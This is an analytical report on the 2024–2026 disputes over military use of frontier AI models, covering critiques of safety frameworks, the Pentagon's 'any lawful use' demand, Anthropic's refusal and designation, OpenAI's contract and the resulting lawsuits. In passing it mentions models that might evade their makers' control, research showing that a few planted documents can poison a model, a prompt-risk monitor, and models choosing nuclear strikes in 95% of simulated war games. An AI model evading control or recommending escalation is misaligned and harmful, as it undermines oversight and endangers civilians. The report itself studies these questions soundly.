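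The complaint that safety frameworks neglect military use is largely correct. Google's framework, for example, does not clearly cover military customers. But this neglect does not mean that the better-known danger, that AI could help novices make biological weapons, is unreal. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give such help. Someone can accept everything in *Mind the Gap* about Gaza and still give priority to preventing an engineered pandemic that kills millions. A government could restrict both uses.

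There was little evidence on targeting in 2024. The paper acknowledges that the Israeli systems were not foundation models, and those systems worked on information that an army had collected. Its other examples were mostly sales pitches, such as a Microsoft proposal to use OpenAI's image generator to help Pentagon computers "see" battlefields. Its prediction has held up better than its examples. By early 2025, the Israeli army was reported to be using commercial models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, and in 2026 American forces were reported to have used Claude to identify targets in Iran.

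Removing personal data from training, the paper's remedy, would make it harder for a stalker or a foreign agency to extract someone's details from a public model. It would do little to restrain an army that supplies its own intercepts and asks the model to analyse them, which is closer to what the Pentagon bought in 2025. Separating military from commercial models would deal with some of the security problems, but the paper acknowledges that a purpose-built military model would still make mistakes. CDAO instead chose a policy it called "commercial-first".

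### "Safety revisionism"

The second paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, April 2025), criticises AI safety directly. Published three months before the July awards, it argues that AI companies and "AI safety"-focused organisations had taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering and stripped it of its meaning. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism" and think it lets unsafe systems into the military.

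Their model of how to do it properly is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and then on civilian nuclear power. Starr held that experts should calculate a technology's risks, but that society should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He proposed this during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so they do not think competition with China excuses anyone from setting limits now.

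Once a limit exists, engineers can design to it. The paper gives the example of safety integrity levels, which state how often a protective function may fail when needed. The limit is once in 10,000 times at the strictest level and once in ten at the loosest. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system meets its limit in a particular setting.

According to the paper, AI companies have reversed this order. Google DeepMind's framework referred to setting a robustness target "based on a safety case", when the case should show that a system meets an existing target. Anthropic wanted to argue that its models would not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability or defining the term. AI companies also use "red-teaming" to mean prompting a model until it produces something harmful, whereas in computer security it means staging an attack on an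 organisation to test its response. The paper compares general AI tests with aircraft certification, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements and no test certifies vehicles in general.

They also describe what happens when armies skip these steps. The Israeli army used foundation models on intercepted Arabic, although the models had poor accuracy in that language. It also estimated how many civilians were in an area by counting mobile phones, which missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died. Errors in the first system can feed into the next and accumulate before a commander sees the result.

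The criticism of the borrowed words is persuasive, at least when a company uses them to reassure a military buyer. Google has since moved a little closer to the older practice by requiring safety cases in its February 2025 framework. But it still decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, which is the critics' main complaint.

A defender of the frameworks would answer that they address a different question, which is whether releasing a model to millions of people could lead to a disaster. Nobody has failure statistics for an event that has never happened, so for a model that might one day evade its makers' control, a test of its capabilities may be the best evidence available. The paper partly allows for this, since it accepts that capability tests can be useful if someone adapts them systematically. Its objection still applies whenever a company or a general treats such a test as proof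 that a model is fit for targeting.

It is harder to show that AI safety language weakened military standards. The paper's main American example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that studied generative AI and tested its capabilities instead of starting from established safety practice. But the Pentagon chose that approach itself, and the paper cites no case in which officials accepted a company's safety framework in place of a military standard. Hegseth's department halved its independent testing office in 2025, and the Brennan Center found that it had also sharply reduced its work on assessing civilian harm. A simpler explanation for both cuts is that the administration regarded caution as an obstacle.

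The paper also groups together people who disagree. Its references for the arms-race argument include an article by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Both wanted America to stay competitive, but that spring they mainly proposed that great powers deter one another from racing to superintelligence. MIRI and PauseAI want development to stop, and MIRI criticised the companies' frameworks that year for inspiring unreasonable confidence, a judgement Khlaaf and Myers West would share. Their charge fits Anthropic much better, because it sold Claude to the Pentagon partly by pointing to its safety testing and told the public that democracies had to stay ahead.

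The paper argues against judging military AI by whether it makes fewer mistakes than people, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a sound reason to be careful, but it is the argument a military reader is least likely to accept. A commander choosing between a tired analyst and a piece of software will want to know which is wrong more often. A better reply would be that one flawed model can repeat the same mistake across thousands of cases, whereas tired analysts make different ones.

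The strongest evidence for the paper's argument is in the contracts that the Pentagon signed three months later. They required all four companies to provide "risk forecasting", on the grounds that frontier laboratories had "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". Khlaaf told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the work. Formally, the companies only gave advice and the Pentagon made the decisions, which Starr's division of labour allows. But Starr also assumed that elected representatives, regulators and the public would have a say in how much risk was acceptable, and these forecasts went to the Pentagon under contracts that the public could not read.

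## January to March 2026: Anthropic refuses two military uses

The frontier AI companies loosened their military rules voluntarily in 2024 and 2025. In January 2026 the Pentagon began to demand looser rules, asking for contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of a company's models. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier's products from military systems and contracts. The Pentagon had previously reserved that label for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries.

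### The January order

On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, signed a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He wanted an "AI-first" force and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Commanders were to get the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. One of his seven priority projects was to build AI agents that support decisions, from planning a campaign to executing the "kill chain", the military's term for the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

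Hegseth also wanted models free from any usage policy that might limit lawful military work. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. This reversed Anthropic's 2024 arrangement of general bans with selected exceptions, because the new term let customers do anything the law did not forbid. Defense One (2026) concluded that AI would have to meet only the legal standard that governs force in general.

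Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) went further, saying Hegseth had "apparently removed" the rule that operators of autonomous weapons must be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. That overstates what he did. The rule is part of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which Hegseth did not mention. In April the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) still described it as current.

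Human Rights Watch had grounds for concern. Hegseth had also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive requirements not in statute, and the directive is only department policy. Congress has required the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days, but this requirement does not prevent changes.

The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service explains that a commander who assesses the surroundings and decides to launch a weapon has exercised human judgement, even if the weapon then picks its own targets. "Any lawful use" could therefore include such weapons once the Pentagon had approved them. Anthropic could keep Claude out of them only with a clause of its own.

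### Four days in February

Anthropic and the Pentagon had been negotiating for months. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, American forces used Claude in the January operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked the Pentagon about its use of the model, and officials began to worry that the company might try to block some missions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that it had never objected to a particular operation. Emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, became public in a lawsuit that summer. Constantin (2026), who reported on them for The Next Web, found that Amodei had held to the same two limits throughout.

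Claude was then the only AI model on several of the Pentagon's classified systems, as the international law blog Opinio Juris noted in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026). This gave Anthropic some leverage, but it also gave the Pentagon a good reason not to want its access to depend on one company's consent.

On Tuesday 24 February, Hegseth summoned Amodei to a meeting and reportedly gave him until the end of business on Friday to back down. OpenAI and xAI had reportedly already accepted the new terms, according to a Verge article reposted by techyes (2026).

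In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to force the company to drop its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, because one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential. They do conflict as descriptions of Claude, but they did not have to agree as bargaining threats, since the Pentagon needed only one of them to work.

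On the day of the meeting, Anthropic also published version 3.0 of its policy for managing severe risks from its own models. The company had originally pledged to stop training new models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance, and Opinio Juris describes the new version as lower and more loosely worded. There is no evidence that the Pentagon caused the change, which concerned catastrophic risk and not military customers. But Anthropic loosened this voluntary limit in the same week that it risked its government business to keep two others. A year earlier, Google had tightened its safety framework on the day it dropped its weapons pledge.

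The Pentagon sent what officials called their "best and final offer" on Wednesday night, according to CBS News, as cited by Common Dreams. On Thursday its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said the department was asking only to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

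Amodei refused that evening. Anthropic said the latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either use, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Michael responded with the personal attack that gave Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) its headline.

Parnell said the Pentagon wanted neither use. But The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon* reports that on Friday afternoon Anthropic learned the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data collected from Americans, which could include their questions to chatbots, search histories, movements and credit-card transactions. Anthropic's leaders refused, and the deal collapsed. Parnell and Amodei may both have been sincere, because Parnell was ruling out illegal surveillance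 while Amodei was worried about data that the government can legally buy.

On the same day, 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, told military contractors and suppliers not to work with the company, and allowed up to six months to move to other products. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic said it had heard nothing directly from the government and argued that the relevant law covers only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts, not a contractor's other business.

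The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that its wording was as narrow as the company had expected. He apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post, which he had written within hours of the announcements on 27 February, and promised to supply Claude at nominal cost until the military found a replacement. He wrote that Anthropic had "much more in common" with the department than it had differences. The company sued on 9 March.

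### A principle and a judgement about reliability

Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for his two refusals. He rejected mass domestic surveillance because it is incompatible with democratic values. He argued that the law does not prevent it because the law has not caught up with AI. Agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a picture of any person's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Because he objected to a legal practice, a contract that allowed every lawful use could not have satisfied him.

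Anthropic also called such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, yet its limit protects only Americans. When Jacobine (2026) posted Amodei's statement on the EA Forum, a commenter called PabloAMC asked why. PabloAMC is not American and could not remember having criticised Anthropic before. Another user, Pablo, complained that critics often ignore the hard trade-offs the company faces, but agreed that the nationality of the people under surveillance makes no difference.

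A reasonable defence of the narrower limit is that a government that watches its own citizens can use what it learns against opponents and journalists, and so weaken the elections meant to restrain it. Spying on foreigners does less damage of that kind. This defence fits Amodei's language about democracy better than it fits the claim about fundamental rights, since foreigners have those rights too.

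Amodei refused to supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons because today's frontier models are not reliable enough and the oversight such weapons need does not exist yet. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He called the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

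An EA Forum commenter called quinn summarised this position as "not wrong but early", reading Amodei as saying that Anthropic would be happy to power such weapons once the models were good enough. The commenter worried that some of Anthropic's employees and supporters had missed this. This reading goes a little beyond the text, because Amodei also asked for oversight. But his statement doesn't rule out supplying the weapons later, and his offer of joint research suggests that he was willing to help make that possible sooner.

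The disarmament groups want limits that still apply when the technology improves, because some of their concerns do not depend on how accurate a weapon is. Stop Killer Robots argues against "digital dehumanisation", its term for the way technology can reduce the value of a human life. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the CCW meeting in Geneva on 4 March, it also welcomed draft wording under which states cannot transfer responsibility to machines.

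Human Rights Watch relies more on practical failings. It argued that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, would miss subtle signs of people's intentions, and could carry biases against people of colour, women and people with disabilities. Much better weapons might overcome several of these problems, so this part of its case is closer to Amodei's than its tone suggests. Better technology is less likely to resolve its concern about accountability, because if nobody can explain why a weapon chose its target, it is difficult to hold an operator or developer responsible, however rarely it makes a mistake.

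FLI took the disarmament side of this argument. In the *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), FLI's founder and chair wrote that fully autonomous weapons would be dangerous "even if they could be made effective". Tegmark thought they could escalate a conflict by accident and would spread easily, giving terrorists and hostile states cheap tools for assassination and mass killing. He wanted the United States and the rest of the world to prohibit them. FLI's 2015 open letter had made much the same case about cheap weapons.

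Jacobine made the related argument that fully autonomous weapons give law-abiding democracies little advantage, because human reflexes are already close to the best possible. Jacobine said they help dictators a great deal, because machines cannot refuse an order, as an AI safety commenter had also warned in 2024. The point about orders is strong, but the one about reflexes is doubtful, since guns that shoot down incoming missiles are automatic because people are too slow.

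Whether Amodei's "not yet" could ever change depends partly on how language models work. Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026) points out that static training data can hardly capture a battlefield. Another weakness is that language models produce text by predicting likely words. OpenAI's research describes some false output as mathematically inevitable, and Anthropic's found that a small number of planted documents can corrupt a model of any size. Even if some errors are unavoidable, Amodei did not ask for perfection, and soldiers make errors too, so this evidence supports caution more than a permanent ban.

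Anthropic also faced pressure from the other direction. On 26 February, Fast Company's *Anthropic's autonomous weapons stance could prove out of step with modern war* (2026) suggested that the company's position might not be workable given how armies now fight. Amodei had partly conceded this when he wrote that autonomous weapons might become critical.

The weapons exception had little practical effect on the Pentagon at the time. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the military was using Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, and Anthropic said that to the best of its knowledge neither exception had affected any government mission. The dispute over weapons was mainly about who would decide on future uses. If The Atlantic's account is right, the surveillance exception mattered sooner.

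### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, within hours of Hegseth's announcement. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. It claimed the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

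| | Anthropic's condition | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful national security uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes", with limits tied mostly to existing law and policy |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; from 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
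| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons while models are unreliable and oversight is lacking | The system may not independently direct weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Safeguards | Contract terms and limits built into Claude | OpenAI's own filters, cloud-only access and security-cleared staff |

The weapons clause is much weaker than the red line it is supposed to protect. It applies only where some other rule requires human control, but Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement, which a commander can exercise before the weapon chooses its targets. *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, published by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, noted that there is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon and said that OpenAI's red lines look "pretty thin" on closer inspection.

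OpenAI relied more on the technical arrangement. Its models would run only in the cloud and not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer, which it said fully autonomous weapons would need. OpenAI would also run its own filters, and its staff could see whether the Pentagon was breaking a limit on use. This arrangement is better than what the public knew of Anthropic's 2024 deal, when critics complained that the company could not inspect how analysts used Claude.

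But the cloud restriction does not prevent the use of models for decision support. An analyst can ask a model in a data centre to rank targets, which someone else can then attack. OpenAI's three red lines do not clearly cover this, although the last one might if a court or the company counted a ranked list as an automated decision.

OpenAI also argued that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so a later policy change would not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09 only in the sentence that requires testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, so the Pentagon could argue that a newer policy applies.

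On 2 March OpenAI added language on surveillance to its Pentagon agreement. The Pentagon accepted that its people may not deliberately track or monitor Americans, even with commercially purchased personal data. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for incidental surveillance, but the amendment directly addresses the purchased records that had worried Amodei.

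This makes the collapse of Anthropic's talks harder to explain. If The Atlantic is right, on Friday the Pentagon insisted on analysing bulk data about Americans, and by Monday it had agreed with OpenAI not to use such data to monitor them. Officials may have cared less about the limit than about which company set it, and in what tone. Or OpenAI's wording may allow more than it appears to, because it begins by tying the ban to existing law.

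OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms. OpenAI said it had wanted to calm the dispute. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, concluded that the Pentagon had set a precedent for every other supplier by punishing the company that refused and rewarding the one that signed first.

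### Staff and customers

Employees of other companies had taken Anthropic's side before the deadline. On 26 February more than 100 Google workers asked Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, for similar limits on the military's use of Gemini, according to a New York Times report that Fortune cited. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is standing up to the US Department of War* (2026) reported that more than 300 people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting the same two limits.

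These letters asked for less than Google's staff had demanded during Project Maven, when they opposed building any warfare technology. Staff now accepted much military work and objected to its two most extreme uses. This request was easier for a company to grant, but it might achieve little, since OpenAI could say it shared both limits and still sign a contract for all lawful purposes. The executive in charge of OpenAI's robotics team resigned in protest a few days later, according to CIGI.

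Some customers boycotted ChatGPT over the deal. This made sense for people who objected to OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon, but switching to Claude was an odd way to oppose military AI in general, since Anthropic had been first onto the classified network and wanted to stay there.

### The case for the Pentagon

Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, made the best argument for the Pentagon's side when he asked whether elected leaders or company executives should regulate the armed forces. Even a term that nearly everyone supports, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, requires somebody to judge who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. A supplier that writes such a term into a contract gains a say in those judgements, which normally belong to the government.

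Amodei had tried to answer this objection by writing that private companies should not take part in operational decisions, and that Anthropic's exceptions covered broad areas of use. Luckey had still identified a real difficulty, because somebody has to decide whether a particular job falls inside one of those areas. The talks reportedly broke down over one such question, whether analysing bulk data about Americans amounts to mass surveillance.

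Rob Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, answered Luckey and two other critics in a video recorded on 25 March. He conceded that the Pentagon might reasonably prefer a supplier that was easier to work with, and could have ended the contract for that reason. He objected to its use of a supply chain designation instead, which discourages other firms from dealing with Anthropic and so punishes it far beyond the contract. He called this attempted "corporate murder".

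In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a post in an AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz likewise wrote that Anthropic was content either to keep the existing contract or to let the Pentagon terminate it and help with the handover. He also called "all lawful use" highly unusual contract language. Luckey's argument therefore justifies changing suppliers, but it does not justify the designation.

Wiblin disputed the charge that Anthropic was being undemocratic. He argued that the company could not have cut the military off suddenly under the existing contract, that a far-sighted secretary of defense might welcome limits that would also bind a less scrupulous successor, and that undemocratic governments are the ones that force people to work on projects they oppose. He also cited a poll by YouGov and The Economist, in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military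 use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants.

The poll shows that Anthropic's position was popular, but it does not settle who should impose the restriction, because someone can want a limit and still think that Congress should write it. Wiblin's point about coercion is stronger, but it does not answer Luckey either, because he can accept that a company may refuse to sell and still object to one that sells only if it keeps a say in how its product is used.

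Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, accused the AI safety movement of hypocrisy, complaining that everyone who had wanted government control of AI was now against it. His target included Wiblin, who had called for more public oversight of AI for years. Wiblin replied that people can support a power and oppose a particular use of it. Someone who thinks a fire chief should be able to close streets for safety can still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes. The comparison works because wanting independent checks on dangerous models does not commit anyone to helping the government watch its citizens.

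Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that Anthropic had been naive. He reasoned that if Amodei is right to compare AI to nuclear weapons, no government will tolerate a private company that controls such power and sets conditions on its use, so Anthropic had to submit or expect the state to try to destroy it. Wiblin thought this might be a good prediction of how powerful governments behave, but that it gave nobody a reason to approve of that behaviour.

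He also doubted that it described the Pentagon's motives. A government that saw AI as a private nuclear arsenal, he argued, would have asked Congress for new powers, regulated the whole industry and tried to keep researchers on its side. Instead, the government had singled out one company and offered the others looser terms. His reply is convincing about this dispute, but Thompson's warning may still prove right about a later one, when the models are more powerful and the government has more reason to fear them.

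Wiblin, who works at one of the seven AI safety organisations, took a clear position in his video, though he spoke in the first person and mostly defended Anthropic against its critics. FLI also spoke out. It is unclear whether the Center for AI Safety, MIRI, PauseAI, ControlAI or Encode commented on the dispute in these weeks.

One EA Forum commenter on Wiblin's transcript knew nobody in the community who had taken the government's side, but was uneasy that many people had become increasingly uncritical supporters of Anthropic because the government was, in the commenter's view, so obviously in the wrong. Two commenters under Amodei's statement did object to the substance of Anthropic's red lines. Both were individuals, though, and the two organisations known to have spoken mostly praised or defended the company.

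### Too narrow, and only a promise

Tegmark commended Anthropic and OpenAI for standing up for the principle that AI should never kill people "without meaningful human control", though neither company had promised that. Anthropic had refused weapons that operate with no human involvement, but the campaigners' standard also rules out weapons whose operator approves a machine's suggestions without time to think. OpenAI signed its contract with the Pentagon on the day FLI published the statement.

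Four American and international rights groups, the Abolitionist Law Center, Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and Tech Justice Law, filed a brief addressing decision support in Anthropic's lawsuit on 13 March, supporting neither side. Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) explains their argument that when software recommends targets within seconds, the person who makes the final decision is little more than a rubber stamp. One of their lawyers, Maddy Batt, said that Anthropic's "meager restrictions" should not set the standard, because they permit mass civilian deaths and the mass surveillance of non-citizens in the United States. The groups filed the brief two weeks into the war with Iran, in which American forces were reportedly using Claude.

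The groups repeated the argument at greater length in June, in Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026). The laws of war require an army to check that a target is military and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. The groups argued that soldiers who did those checks properly would lose much of the time AI saved, so the gain in speed depends on skipping them.

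That is too sweeping as a general rule, because software can shorten the search for information without shortening the checks. But the danger is real when commanders treat speed as the goal, and Hegseth had written "speed wins" in his January strategy. The brief also cited a study in which leading models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, chose nuclear strikes in 95% of simulated war games. Simulations are a poor guide to real war, but a system that tends to recommend escalation can do harm even if a person always makes the decision.

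Neither red line covers this kind of work, and Amodei listed operational planning and intelligence analysis among the uses he was proud of. Anthropic therefore disagreed with the rights groups about most of what the military did with Claude, and with the Pentagon about only a small part of it.

None of the four rights groups is among the twelve organisations, and few responses by disarmament groups to the refusal itself are on record. Human Rights Watch responded most directly. It treated the Pentagon's rejection of the red lines as a sign that the US military was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards on new weapons, and did not dwell on Anthropic's merits. It asked governments meeting at the CCW in Geneva that week to support and strengthen the draft treaty on autonomous weapons.

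Stop Killer Robots was also in Geneva. In *Box IV* (2026), another statement on 4 March, it asked delegates to turn the draft text into a legally binding agreement and to delete a phrase that set some requirements apart from states' legal obligations. No statement from the coalition on the Anthropic dispute has come to light, nor has one from Amnesty International in February or March. According to Amnesty's *Global* (2026), the organisation first wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the human rights risks of military AI on 5 May. OpenAI replied a week later, but Anthropic had not replied when Amnesty published the exchange. It is unclear whether ICRAC or Article 36 commented.

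Outside the twelve, *Anthropic's line in the sand*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), praised the refusal but did not treat it as an answer to the wider debate. It noted that other companies had given way to the Pentagon's demands.

FLI and Human Rights Watch both wanted legal limits. Tegmark wrote that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked American lawmakers to turn both red lines into law. Human Rights Watch asked for a treaty. A law would also meet Luckey's objection, because elected officials would then set the restrictions on the military. The Congressional Research Service wrote that Congress could put Directive 3000.09 into statute, require more reports, or refuse to fund autonomous weapons or particular uses of AI. By late April members had introduced bills, but Congress had passed no law on how the Pentagon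 may use AI models or how reliable they must be.

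## March to December 2026: Wartime use, court rulings and the Geneva weapons talks

The war with Iran began at about the time Hegseth announced the designation of Anthropic as a security risk. The armed forces had up to six months to stop using Claude, and were still using it when the war began. Between August and September, two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon could make this designation. In November, governments met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, but did not agree to negotiate one.

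### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

Evidence of what Claude did in Venezuela and Iran comes mainly from press reports, which say American forces used it in the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro and later to identify targets in Iran. Judges have confirmed its military use only in general terms. The appeals court in Washington wrote in April that the Department of War began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

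The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August, gives more detail about one operation in which Claude was used. An unnamed Anthropic executive commented on that use to a Pentagon software supplier. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated with Anthropic, took the comment as the company questioning a mission, and later listed it among the reasons for the designation. The order does not name the operation, but its description resembles press accounts of the Maduro raid. The record leaves open whether the executive doubted Claude's competence or the mission itself. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. Michael wrote that the existing contract clearly permitted it.

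The reported work in Iran also falls outside both red lines. Picking targets abroad is not surveillance of Americans, and a weapon is not fully autonomous if a person approves each strike. The speed of the campaign suggests that this approval may have involved little review. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, says that the Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day and was reportedly aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. The Guardian gave no source for the first figure and credited the second to investigative reporting. Neither figure is specific to Claude.

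A thousand decisions an hour is one every 3.6 seconds. If 100 officers share the work, each has six minutes per target. That may be enough to confirm a missile site that analysts have watched for years, but probably not to find out who is inside a house. Anthropic's red line on weapons would permit strikes on either target.

Anthropic had also given up more of its earlier restrictions than the public dispute suggested. In June 2024 it kept its bans on weapons and malicious cyber operations even for selected government agencies. By January 2026, according to Lin's order, its policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. In talks that began in autumn 2025, it agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions and insisted only on the two red lines. The LessWrong commenter's 2024 warning that Anthropic would probably loosen its weapons rules was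 more accurate than the February headlines implied.

The order also settles the 2024 argument about whether Anthropic could check what agencies did with Claude, establishing that it could not. The restrictions were purely contractual, and Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company therefore had no way of its own to find out whether the Pentagon respected the red lines in Iran.

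Disarmament groups responded more to the use of AI in the war than to Claude's part in it. Amnesty addressed the suppliers most directly, in its May letters to OpenAI and Anthropic and its June joint statement. In August, Stop Killer Robots argued for treaty negotiations in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), citing reports that linked military AI to serious harm to civilians in American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza.

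The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an AI safety organisation, wrote in September of "accidental school strikes and the automated killing of civilians" but did not name a country or company. It is unclear whether the other six AI safety organisations, Human Rights Watch, ICRAC or Article 36 commented on Claude's reported use in either operation.

### The companies that replaced Anthropic

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI signed a contract for "all lawful purposes", xAI reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Google later opened Gemini to classified networks. OpenAI published parts of its contract, but it is unclear what limits, if any, Google and xAI obtained.

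In the leaked internal post for which he later apologised, Amodei called the "safety layer" OpenAI had agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater" and much of what the two said about it "straight up lies". His criticism is reasonable for the contract's weapons clause but weaker on enforcement. OpenAI expected to see whether the Pentagon was breaking a limit, whereas Anthropic could not see this. If OpenAI's arrangement works as described, OpenAI could enforce its rules better than Anthropic could, though the rules were looser.

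The strongest reactions came from staff at the companies that stayed, with the resignation at OpenAI and the open letters and union drive at Google. It is unclear whether any of the seven AI safety organisations responded to Google's or xAI's classified work.

The Pentagon did not cut off Anthropic entirely. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it offered for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed officials at several agencies. News reports said that agencies including the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Lin cited this as a sign that the government did not really fear the company.

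### Two laws and two lawsuits

Hegseth had excluded Anthropic under two laws. One lets the secretary keep a risky supplier out of sensitive military systems. Congress passed it after a 2010 debate about malicious code in imported technology. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the administrative law blog Notice & Comment calls rarely used.

Anthropic could challenge the first exclusion before an ordinary federal judge, but the 2018 law requires a company to file in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it had not received the Pentagon's written determination until ten days after suing.

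On 26 March Lin suspended President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic, Hegseth's order to military contractors and the exclusion under the older law. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. It cited "an active military conflict" but agreed to hear the case quickly, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

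### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

In August Lin made her decision final and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. On free speech, she found that Anthropic's public criticism was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the criticism was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to show that it would have treated a company the same way if it had refused the same terms but stayed silent.

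Lin thought it had failed to show this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until newspapers reported the dispute. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", blaming the refusal on the movement from which much of the AI safety field had grown.

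The government had a better argument on this point than the ruling suggests. On 24 February Hegseth had told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" within three days or face the designation. The designation therefore looks like punishment for refusing a contract at least as much as for talking about it, though Lin noted that press coverage of the talks had already begun. But the ultimatum also weakens the government's case, because signing a contract would not make a company safe if it were planning sabotage.

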